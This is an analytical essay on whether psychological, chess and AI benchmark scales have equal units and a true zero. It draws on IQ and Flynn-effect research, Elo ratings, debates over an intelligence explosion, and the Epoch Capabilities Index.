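In this table, stronger pupils do better on every kind of question, and every group does better on easier questions, but the scores don't fit the assumption that success depends on ability plus easiness. Middling pupils do better on hard questions (30%) than weak pupils do on medium ones (20%), so under that assumption the step in ability from weak to middling must be bigger than the step in easiness from hard to medium. Strong pupils do better on medium questions (80%) than middling pupils do on easy ones (70%), so the step from middling to strong must be bigger than the step from medium to easy. Together, these mean that the step from weak to strong must be bigger than the step from hard to easy. Strong pupils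 should then do better on hard questions than weak pupils do on easy ones, but they do worse (50% against 60%).

No numbers for ability and easiness could add up to produce this table. Rescaling the percentages without changing their order wouldn't help, because the argument depends only on which of two results is higher. The table violates a condition called double cancellation. If results met this condition and a few others at every combination of levels, Luce and Tukey's theorem would give interval scales for both ability and easiness.

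That requirement is hard to test with real data. Success rates contain chance errors, so a small violation may mean nothing, and many tables will pass a single check by luck. Michell complains that psychologists have rarely tried. Wright responds with the Rasch model, a simple item response model that he says produces an interval scale from right and wrong answers.

The theorem itself also limits claims about growth. Suppose a pupil's ability is 1, 2 and 3 in successive years on a scale where ability and easiness add up. One can replace those values with 2, 4 and 8, transform the easiness values in the same way, and multiply instead of adding. Every comparison in the data comes out the same. Wright notes that any interval scale can be turned into ratio form this way, and thinks the distinction has no mathematical importance. But it matters a great deal when asking whether ability is growing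 linearly or exponentially, because even data that passed every test would be compatible with both answers.

Many psychologists think these concerns are irrelevant. In *Some Issues in the Measurement-Statistics Controversy*, Gaito (1986) defends the usual practice of calculating averages and correlations without first proving that a scale has equal units. He quotes Arnold Binder's observation that IQ researchers ignored the warnings, treated their scores as ordinary numbers, and built a body of knowledge as useful for prediction as any in the social sciences. Gaito adds that statistical tests often give similar results before and after a transformation that is not allowed under the theory.

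This is a good defence of using IQ to predict school grades. But Gaito separates statistical conclusions, which concern only the numbers, from empirical conclusions about what the numbers stand for, and he agrees that the properties of the scale matter for empirical conclusions, such as "Mental growth slows down after age ten". The successes Binder lists are mostly correlations and comparisons between groups, which change little when the scale is moderately and unevenly stretched, so they are little evidence that the units are equal.

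### The search for a zero

In the 1920s two American psychologists tried to find the point at which intelligence is zero. One of them, Edward Thorndike, used the difficulty of tasks. In *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1927), he and his colleagues relied on expert judgements of extremely easy tasks to look for those that need barely any intellect. The zero this gives depends on what the experts already take intellect to be.

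Louis Thurstone, who later proposed the seven primary mental abilities, approached the question through the spread of scores. Other researchers used a unit based on how much children of the same age differ from each other. In *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, Thurstone (1927) began by objecting that a unit has to be constant and that this one fluctuates from one age to another.

His remedy, absolute scaling, uses questions that children of different ages have all answered. Suppose half of seven-year-olds and 75% of eight-year-olds get question A right, while 7% of seven-year-olds and 37% of eight-year-olds get question B right. If ability follows a bell curve at each age, the two questions are about 1.5 standard deviations apart for the seven-year-olds but only 1 standard deviation apart for the eight-year-olds. The distance between the questions is the same for everyone, so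 a standard deviation at age 8 must be 1.5 times as large as one at age 7. Question A's difficulty matches the ability of the average seven-year-old and is two-thirds of a standard deviation below that of the average eight-year-old. Two-thirds of a standard deviation at age 8 equals one standard deviation at age 7, so the average child gained that much over the year.

Thurstone then set the zero in *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement* (1928, reprinted in 1973), using the fact that the spread of ability shrinks towards younger ages. If the spread keeps shrinking along a straight line as the average falls, it eventually disappears, and he took that point as zero intelligence. In the example, the spread falls from 1.5 to 1 as the average falls by 1 unit, so it would reach zero 2 units below the average seven-year-old. Seven-year-olds then have 2 units of intelligence on average and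 eight-year-olds have 3, or 50% more. In Thurstone's own data, the zero fell around the time of birth, which made the result look sensible.

The method is ingenious, and it produces a real ratio scale if one accepts its assumptions. Two of these are that ability follows a bell curve at every age and that the straight line continues through the ages nobody tested. The hardest to accept is that no spread in ability means no ability, because people can vary little in something they all have. For example, nearly everyone is born with ten fingers, so the spread in the number of fingers is close to zero.

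The most famous claim about the speed of mental growth comes from the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who wrote in *Stability and Change in Human Characteristics* (1964) that about half of the intelligence people have at 17 develops by age 4, another 30% between 4 and 8, and the remaining 20% after that. It became a popular argument for preschool programmes.

Much of Bloom's evidence consisted of correlations. Scores at age 4 correlate at about 0.7 with scores at 17, so they account for about half (0.7 squared) of the differences between people's scores at 17. But Bloom's claim is about an amount of growth. If every four-year-old went on to grow by exactly 70 centimetres, height at 4 would predict adult height perfectly, and by the same reasoning children would have finished growing at 4.

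Bloom also had growth curves on an absolute scale like Thurstone's, which do describe amounts, but they depend on where the scale puts zero. If the average four-year-old has 50 points and the average seventeen-year-old has 100, four-year-olds have reached half the adult level. If the true zero is 50 points lower, they have reached two-thirds, and if it is 25 points higher, one-third. The fraction also changes if a point gained at age 3 is worth more or less than a point gained at age 15.

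A few years after Bloom's book, *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement* said that psychologists could not determine what proportion of mature ability each year of childhood contributes, because their scales "have no zero point and no regular unit". Small children probably learn very quickly, and there may be good reasons to fund preschools, but the 50% figure doesn't support either conclusion.

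### Joining school tests into one scale

School systems face Thurstone's problem every year. A test for seven-year-olds is too easy for twelve-year-olds, so each age sits a different test. To follow pupils over time, the publisher puts some of the same questions into the tests for neighbouring ages. Some shared questions link the tests for ages 7 and 8, others link those for 8 and 9, and so on, so that scores from every age can be placed on one scale.

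The shared questions show how the ages overlap, but the publisher still has to decide what counts as an equal step. Suppose the average eight-year-old does better than 84% of seven-year-olds, which on a bell curve is 1 standard deviation above their average. Suppose also that the average nine-year-old does better than 79% of eight-year-olds, which is 0.8 standard deviations above theirs. The table shows three ways to turn these two comparisons into gains.

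| How the publisher joins the ages | Gain from 7 to 8 | Gain from 8 to 9 | Learning looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call each year's average progress "one year" | 1 | 1 | steady |
| Assume the spread is the same at every age | 1 | 0.8 | slowing |
| Let the spread grow by half between 7 and 8, as in Thurstone's method above | 1 | 1.2 | speeding up |

All three methods are used in some form. The first, age or grade equivalents, is popular with parents because "reads like a nine-year-old" is easy to understand. But it makes average growth steady at every age, however much children actually learn, so it can't show whether learning slows down.

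The choice also affects individual pupils. In the early 1980s an American publisher replaced Thurstone's method with an item response model in a widely used series of school tests. Pupils' scores had spread out with age on the old scale but drew closer together on the new one. A headteacher would have concluded from the old scores that weak pupils were falling further behind, and from the new scores that they were catching up.

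### A gap that grows or shrinks

The same uncertainty affects research on whether the gap between black and white children's test scores grows after they start school, one of the most closely studied questions in American education. If the gap does grow, schools might be part of the cause.

Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, examined reading scores from two large national surveys that followed children from the start of kindergarten (about age 5) to third grade (about age 9). On the published scales, the gap between Black and white children grew in both surveys. Bond and Lang then transformed the scores in ways that kept the children in the same order. Plausible transformations of this kind made the gap shrink instead of grow in one survey, and removed much of its growth during the early school years in the other.

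For example, suppose a typical child in one group scores 30 in kindergarten and 80 in third grade, and a typical child in the other group scores 20 and 60. The gap doubles, from 10 points to 20. Now suppose that going from 20 to 40 points takes the same gain in reading ability as going from 40 to 80, so that the base-2 logarithm of the score is the fairer scale. On that scale, the same answers give a gap of 0.58 in kindergarten and 0.42 in third grade, so the gap shrinks by more than a quarter.

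Without any restriction on the transformations, the data showed almost nothing about the trend. They were consistent with both a small gap that declines after kindergarten and a gap that doesn't exist at first and appears later. One group's typical child is behind at both ages on all these scales, so only the change in the gap is in doubt, not its existence.

Bond and Lang later tried to settle the matter by using a unit from outside the test. They rescaled each score according to how much schooling children with that score eventually completed. On that scale the gap stayed roughly constant, and a few measures of family background explained most of it in every grade. Years of schooling can be counted, but the rescaled gap measures how far apart the children's scores predict they will end up in education, rather than how far apart they are in reading. An extra year before leaving school also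 need not be worth the same as an extra year at university.

### The Flynn effect

In 1984 the political philosopher James Flynn received data showing that young Dutch men had made large gains on an IQ test in one generation. By the time he described this in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* (Flynn, 2007), researchers had found similar gains in almost 30 countries. Others had noticed rising scores before Flynn, but *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) credits him with the first systematic description of the trend, now called the Flynn effect.

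Researchers detect the Flynn effect in two ways. They can give the same people an old and a new edition of a test. If people score higher against the old norms, the population's scores have risen since those norms were set. They can also give one edition to children born at different times and compare the scores. Giangrande and colleagues used both methods on 1,187 children from Louisville, Kentucky, who took three editions of Wechsler's children's test between 1957 and 1999. Children born a decade later scored about 3 points higher, which is the usual figure for the twentieth century.

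*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* puts the worldwide increase between 1909 and 2013 at about 30 points for full-scale IQ, 35 for fluid reasoning and 25 for crystallised knowledge. Thirty points is two standard deviations, so an average person in 2013 would have ranked above roughly 98% of people in 1909. This comparison uses only the order of scores, so it holds on any scale that preserves that order, provided that the tests measured the same thing throughout.

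Flynn himself doubted that people had become so much more intelligent. If the average American today has an IQ of 100, projecting the trend backwards gives Americans in 1900 an average between 50 and 70. With scores that low, many of them would count as intellectually disabled by modern standards, but they ran farms, railways and a government. Flynn also cites a test of everyday coping skills that showed no gains in children's communication or social skills while their IQs were rising.

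The gains are also very uneven. Over 55 years, American children gained 18 points on Wechsler's test as a whole. They gained 24 points (4.4 a decade) on Similarities, the part that asks what two things have in common, but only about 3 points (about half a point a decade) each on Vocabulary, Arithmetic and Information. An intelligence test made up only of vocabulary and arithmetic would have shown very little of the Flynn effect.

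Flynn's explanation is that people learned to think in the categories of science. A boy in 1900, asked how a dog and a rabbit are alike, would have said that dogs are useful for hunting rabbits. A boy today says that both are mammals, which is the only one of the two answers that earns full marks. The boy in 1900 might well have known they were both mammals, but wouldn't have thought it worth mentioning.

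If a rise in the general factor caused the gains, scores on each part of the test should have risen in proportion to that part's loading. Giangrande and colleagues found that 8 of the 11 parts departed from this pattern. Scores on Coding, a speed test with symbols, rose about 3 points a decade more than its loading predicted, and scores on Vocabulary rose about 3 points less. Most of the other departures were smaller, and a model with a single rising factor still described the overall gains fairly well.

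Some researchers call gains that don't follow the loadings "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues disagree, pointing out that the harm done by iodine deficiency or a brain injury doesn't follow the loadings either, yet nobody dismisses it. Their argument seems right. People really did get better at many of the tasks on IQ tests, but the rate of 3 points a decade is an average over abilities that grew at very different speeds.

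### Slowing down and going backwards

Recent gains look smaller than earlier ones. Winter and colleagues used two studies from the WAIS-5 manual. In one, 186 people took both the new test and its predecessor. In the other, 98 sixteen-year-olds took the new test and the children's version. Both studies gave a Flynn effect of 1.2 points a decade, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 points in comparisons between earlier editions. The exact figure may change with more data, because the samples are small and the pandemic fell between the old norms and the new ones.

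Claiming a slowdown normally requires equal units, but this claim doesn't require them to be exactly equal. The slowdown from 3 points to 1.2 would be an illusion only if each point gained recently were worth two and a half times as much as a point gained in the last century, and it is hard to think of a reason why it would be.

The rate at which scores rise matters in American death penalty cases. In 2002 the Supreme Court banned the execution of people with an intellectual disability, for which the usual threshold is an IQ of about 70. Professional guidelines correct for old norms by subtracting 0.3 points for every year since the publisher collected them. If a defendant scored 74 on a test with 16-year-old norms, the corrected score would be about 69. At the newer rate of 1.2 points a decade, it would be about 72. Courts also allow for measurement error, but a 3-point difference could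 still decide a case.

An average can also hide movements in opposite directions. Winter and colleagues describe a study of more than 10,000 American adolescents, which found that scores on a reasoning test rose by 2.3 points a decade among thirteen-year-olds and fell by 1.7 among eighteen-year-olds. Scores rose by 3.5 points among those with an IQ above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70. Researchers have reported outright declines in other countries, including Norway and Denmark. A decline is in one respect easier to establish than a slowdown, because it requires knowing only which scores are higher, not by how much.

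### Whether old and new scores mean the same

Even to rank two generations, a test must measure the same thing in both, which statisticians call measurement invariance. It holds if two people with equal ability, one born in 1950 and the other in 1980, can expect the same score on every part of the test. If the younger one can expect a higher score on some part, the test is biased in favour of the later generation, as a height comparison would be if researchers measured the earlier generation barefoot and the later one in shoes.

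Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked five sets of results for measurement invariance and concluded that it was untenable. Three sets were Dutch, including adult scores from 1967 and 1999, and two came from earlier studies by other researchers. Some parts of the tests were biased, so one can't treat the full gain as a rise in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure. For example, the people tested later might have been more used to multiple-choice questions or more willing to guess.

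The bias can also make intelligence appear to fall. In 2015 two researchers reported that intelligence was falling in France and argued that the cause was biological. Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, found that scores had fallen only on the parts of the test that rely on cultural knowledge. In the five parts with a decline, about a quarter of the questions had become harder for people of equal ability. The more a part depended on culture, the more its scores had dropped (a correlation of 0.95). A question about someone who was famous in the 1990s gets harder as fewer people remember that person, even if intelligence stays the same.

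Other tests do pass. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,392 Austrian residents who took the same test around 2005, 2011 or 2018. Scores rose on every part over the whole period, from 3 IQ points in understanding words to 14 in numerical reasoning. The questions worked the same way in the 2011 and 2018 samples. In Germany, however, *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects* reports that pupils' fluid reasoning fell between 2012 and 2022, on a test that also passed.

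These two results are much better evidence about ability than a simple comparison of IQs, and both may well be correct, since they cover different abilities and ages. But they still don't provide a unit of ability. To check for invariance, researchers must assume a curve that relates ability to the chance of a right answer, then test whether the same curve fits both generations. If they stretched the ability scale and adjusted the curve to match, it would fit just as well, but the size of the gains would be different.

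## Is progress in computer chess linear or exponential?

Lewis points out that games largely avoid the problem of construct validity, because being good at a game and winning it are almost the same thing. A high IQ, by contrast, is only indirect evidence that someone is good at what people want from intelligence. Chess also has a rating system with a precise meaning, and the record of computers' play goes back to the 1950s. That record should be the best candidate for showing whether growth in machine ability is linear or exponential.

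### How chess ratings work

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that most chess organisations use in some form. It predicts the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0, and player A's expected score against player B is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A player's rating goes up after a better result than the formula predicted, and down after a worse one.

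| A's lead in rating | A's expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

The odds here are A's expected points divided by B's. A graph of the expected score against the lead is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. It serves as a link function, which converts a gap in ability into an expected score. The ECI uses the same link function.

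Each further 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten. This follows from an older formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which assigns each player a strength and takes the ratio of two strengths as the odds. A player of strength 30 has odds of 3 to 1 against a player of strength 10. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a Bradley-Terry strength, multiplied by one constant and added to another (Glickman, 2025, *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*).

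The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. According to *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017), chess officials fixed it through the ratings of some historical players. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which holds tournaments between things that AI models have built, sets the average rating at 1000. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a player rated 2800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1400. Bradley-Terry strength has a true zero, the strength of a player who loses to everyone. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any given opponent, so Lewis accepts strength as a ratio scale of winning odds.

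### The same record on three scales

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess ratings to argue against an intelligence explosion, in a series of posts on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed the idea of such an explosion in 1965, writing that a machine far more intelligent than any human could design even better machines. Felten's graph of computer chess ratings was close to a straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and algorithm performance had both grown exponentially. He argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence will bring only linear gains in its ability to design the next one. Intelligence at time T would then grow like T log T, barely faster than linearly.

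*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about chess from programs built between 1957 and 2019. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, and each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. For the board game Go, the gain was 246 points. The paper contrasted this pattern with the power law that economists usually assume, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor.

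In August 2026 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord replied to arguments of this kind in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The paper doesn't mention Felten's posts, but the reply applies to them directly. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so steady gains in Elo mean exponential growth in the odds of winning. Felten put the historical rate at about 50 points a year. At that rate, a program's odds against a fixed opponent grow by a factor of 10 to the power 50/400, or about 1.33, every year, and double about every 2.4 years. The table shows this for a program that starts level with its opponent.

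| | Start | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | Progress looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo lead | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | steady |
| Winning odds | 1 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 316 to 1 | 5,623 to 1 | exponential |
| Expected score | 50% | 94.7% | 99.7% | 99.98% | slowing |

These rows are all correct. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares the last two in the same way and concludes that "Bradley-Terry scores are mighty, while win-rates are meek."

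The finding about computing power also changes shape when ratings are converted to odds. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by four, so every tenfold increase in computing power quadruples the odds. This is a power law, the pattern that Thompson and colleagues contrasted with their result. They also fitted a power law to the ratings themselves and got an exponent of 0.05, which means that doubling the computing power raises the rating by about 3.5%. They compared such exponents with 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of ordinary capital on national income, and concluded that an extra unit of computing brings far less. For chess, that comparison depends on the Elo scale's arbitrary zero. Subtracting 1,000 points from every rating would roughly double the exponent without changing any game's result. On the odds scale, the exponent is about 0.6.

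Felten's forecast also depends on the scale. Suppose a machine's skill at designing machines responds to its intelligence as chess odds respond to computing power. Intelligence would then grow roughly like T to the power 2.5. This is much faster than T log T but still slower than any exponential, so neither version produces an explosion. Choosing between them would require knowing how much design work a better machine gets done, and chess results can't tell us that. (Ord shows that growth to infinity by a fixed date is an exception, since it would appear on both the Elo and the odds scale or on neither.)

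Felten's readers raised the point about odds within days, and he answered it in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that an exponential version of Elo, which he called "ExpElo", makes identical predictions and is equally compelling mathematically. He still considered Elo more natural, but both his reasons concern what suits chess officials: they adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide.

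Lewis notes that a lead of 100 Elo points means a 64% score whether the players are beginners or masters. This makes equal steps in Elo convenient, but equal ratios of strength share this property, so it is no reason to prefer either scale.

One reader objected that chess results only rank players, so any rate of growth is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess. The objection goes a little too far, because results also show how often one player beats another. In the terms of Luce and Tukey's theorem, the results may supply equal units, but they do not determine whether to add ratings or multiply strengths.

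The same choice arises in other AI tasks, though Felten thought they had a clearer natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, accuracy rises by 5 percentage points and then by only 2.5, while the number of right answers per mistake goes from 9 to 19 to 39. In his next post, *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten called measuring intelligence numerically "fraught with complexity".

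### Whether the odds multiply

Both scales assume that odds multiply along a chain of players. If A has odds of 3 to 1 against B, and B has 3 to 1 against C, then A should have 9 to 1 against C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel argue in *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) that in real games, A is often still the favorite against C, but not at the odds this rule predicts.

Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the best player, since A beats each of the others more often than not. But if every pair plays equally often, Elo ranks B first, because B averages 1.40 points from one game against each opponent and A averages 1.10.

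Chess programs can break the rule too. *CHSM8* (2026) rated chess-playing neural networks by their results against a weakened version of the program Stockfish. One network, rated 1890, played two others rated 2001 and 2021. The ratings predicted that it would score about 35% and 32%, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%. Its odds against the weakened Stockfish did not accurately predict its odds against the other networks, so the growth rate of a program's odds may also depend on the choice of fixed opponent.

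Chess officials can check the shape of their curve against game results, whereas IQ publishers have no comparable way to check the bell curve. Lewis recounts that chess ratings originally used the normal curve, and that officials changed to the logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. The two curves are nearly identical for small rating gaps. If both give the stronger player 64% at a gap of 100 points, then at 800 points the logistic curve gives odds of 100 to 1 and the normal curve about 480 to 1.

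### Draws, perfect play and blunders

Draws become a problem as players improve. Glickman analysed 19,453 games between tournament players and found that, for the same gap in rating, stronger pairs drew more often. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that in correspondence chess, where players may usually consult chess programs, top ratings stagnated and draws became nearly inevitable.

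The developers of Stockfish give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. They call it a convincing win, but the winner scored only 58.5%, a lead of about 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the odds are 9.5 to 1 and the lead is about 390 points. Testers can reduce draws by starting games from positions that favour one side, which makes the measured gap larger. Lewis doubts that this still tests ordinary chess, since programs this strong would never have reached such positions by themselves.

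Perfect play also limits how high both scales can go. Felten imagined a program that plays perfectly in half of its games. It would score at least 25% against a perfect opponent, because it would average 50% in those games even if it lost all the others. The perfect player's odds against it are then at most 3 to 1, so more computing could at most triple the program's strength. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a similar levelling off in Connect Four, where ratings rose steadily with the size of the network until play was almost optimal.

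Nobody knows the highest possible rating in chess. The computer scientist Ken Regan estimated in *truth from zero* (2017) that perfect play would rate no higher than 3500 or 3600, though he acknowledged that many people thought this was too low. Felten used that estimate to predict that progress would probably level off within a few years. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses a rougher estimate of 4000, but Stockfish 15.1 had already passed 4000 on some rating lists. The newest version, Stockfish 19, gained up to 44 points over its predecessor.

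So progress continued past the predicted stopping point, but the rating lists don't prove that Regan was wrong, because ratings from different groups of opponents aren't comparable. Stockfish's developers say that placing it on the human scale has become almost impossible. That would require a human to play it long enough to get at least a few wins and draws.

Lewis also doubts that odds measure ability even within chess. The best programs would never lose to a human, however many games they played, so their odds of winning are effectively infinite. Yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. They find moves that no human would, but they win so reliably mainly because they never make a clear mistake.

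For example, suppose a program beats an opponent unless it blunders, which it does in one game out of ten. Its odds of winning are 9 to 1. If its makers reduce the blunders to one game in a thousand, the odds become 999 to 1. Its strength has risen 111-fold and its rating by more than 800 points, although it plays about nine games out of ten exactly as before.

### Abilities that are not contests

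Winning odds also depend on how well a contest separates the better player from the worse one. Lewis notes that the stronger player wins more reliably in tennis than the stronger team does in football. Longer contests separate players better, so someone who wins three games out of four has odds of 3 to 1 in a single game but nearly 9 to 1 in a best-of-five match. Once the odds are large, the match odds grow roughly as the cube of the odds in one game. If there were no draws, single-game odds that grew 33% a year would then produce match odds that grew about 137% a year, even though the players and their moves were the same.

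Chess players can settle this question by agreeing to count single games, because they care about the game. Most useful work has no such natural contest. In an example from Lewis, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, and both apply for the same jobs. An employer who can detect differences as small as 1% will nearly always choose Alice. An employer who can detect only differences of 50% or more will choose almost at random. Alice's odds of beating Bob therefore depend heavily on how well the employer can detect differences, even though her productivity advantage stays the same.

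The same thing happens when AI systems compete on tasks. If one system outscores another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but its programs may be consistently better by only a small amount. It could be far less than a thousand times as useful to an employer.

Counting each right answer as a win against the test turns even an ordinary test into a contest. A pupil who answers 6 of 10 questions correctly on a mathematics test has odds of 3 to 2, and a pupil who answers 4 correctly has odds of 2 to 3, so the first is 2.25 times as strong. These odds have a unit and a true zero, but they measure success at answering those questions, which need not be proportional to mathematical ability.

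## Can an index built from many AI tests show acceleration?

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long, because scores near 0% or 100% barely distinguish systems and most systems pass through the middle quickly. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty into one long scale. The scale resembles chess ratings, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Epoch AI maintains a public version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

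### How the index joins different tests

The ECI is an item response model, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. It treats each benchmark as one question on which an AI model can earn partial credit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, $\alpha_b$, determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

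| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, while WeirdML stays useful over a wider range of abilities.

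A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce all the scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, much as shared questions link school tests for different ages.

Suppose an old test and a new test both have a slope of 0.1. Model P scores 50% on the old test and model Q scores 88%. On the new test, Q scores 12% and model R scores 50%. The equation puts Q 20 points above P and R 20 points above Q, so R is 40 points above P, although P and R never took the same test. R would have scored about 98% on the old test, which looks like a small improvement on Q's 88%.

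The result depends heavily on the slopes. If the new test's slope were 0.2, R would be only 10 points above Q. The evidence for the slope comes from models that took both tests. If their log-odds of success differ by twice as much on the new test as on the old one, the new test's slope must be twice as large.

The calculation does not use release dates, developers or computing power, so Epoch AI has not built any trend over time into the scores. But the data are limited. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks, and Lewis notes that most of the roughly 200 models have been tested on only a minority of them. By comparison, a human ability test may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people.

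### An arbitrary zero, an arbitrary unit and a new method

Every predicted score would stay the same if Epoch AI added 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if it doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis points out that an earlier version of the scale put GPT-5 at 2.7.

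Percentages are therefore meaningless on this scale. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, is 16% above GPT-5. On the earlier scale, where one unit was worth roughly 20 of today's points, the same gain would have been from 2.7 to about 3.9, or more than 40%.

In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI replaced the old method, which looked for the single best-fitting set of values, with a Bayesian one, which works out how plausible each possible value is, given the scores. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the benefits are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved the scores of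 models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. It improved the uncertainty estimates but did not make the units any more equal, because the equation stayed the same.

The new method's model of random variation also can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces these scores with 0.1% and 99.9%. Later that month, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index.

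It might because the equation's curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score taken literally would require infinite capability. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99%, considered alone, puts a model 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, 99.9% puts it 33 points above, and 99.99% puts it 44 points above. A model's other scores limit the effect, and the method allows for noise, so the real differences should be much smaller. But the best models are the most likely to get perfect scores, and any claim that progress has recently sped up depends on those models.

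| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The best score among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with only 6 points a year among earlier non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. Extending the reasoning trend to Fable 5.2's release date predicts that the next record would be about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. This could be the start of faster progress, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that the score is just one data point.

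### What a linear scale would mean

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point gain should be "equally 'impressive'" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. It accepts that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. When the ECI came out, for instance, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI also calls the slope of a trend meaningless in itself, but treats a change in slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down.

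In the equation, linearity means that a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. That factor is about 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI. A commenter on Lewis's essay objected that steady growth in the ECI is therefore exponential growth, as with chess ratings. Steady growth in the ECI does convert to exponential growth in the odds, but at a different rate for each benchmark. At 14 points a year, the odds roughly triple every year on WeirdML and grow 19-fold on ARC-AGI.

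Equal gains may not be equally impressive. The original study estimated that models may have improved about twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the later jump less impressive. Lewis quotes the study's two explanations, that people got used to the improvement gradually because many notable models came out in between, and that the data on early models were sparse. Lewis offers a simpler explanation, that the gaps reflect the assumptions of the statistical model and were never likely to match people's impressions. All three could be partly right, but the first two keep the linear scale by discounting the evidence that would count against it.

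### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI tested for a change in how fast scores rose, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that had set a record and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration.

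Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used statistical criteria that penalise the extra flexibility. One criterion favoured two lines by a factor of about 6, and another by about 13. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the record-setting models, the first criterion favoured two lines about 80% of the time and the second 90%. The size of the change is much less certain, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. The range for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

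The bend also came five months before the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI considers a likely cause. In its later analysis, the trend line for reasoning models starts in September 2024 nearly 5 points above the line for other models, so part of the change may have been a single jump. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a jump, so fitting them may place the bend before the jump, which could explain the early date.

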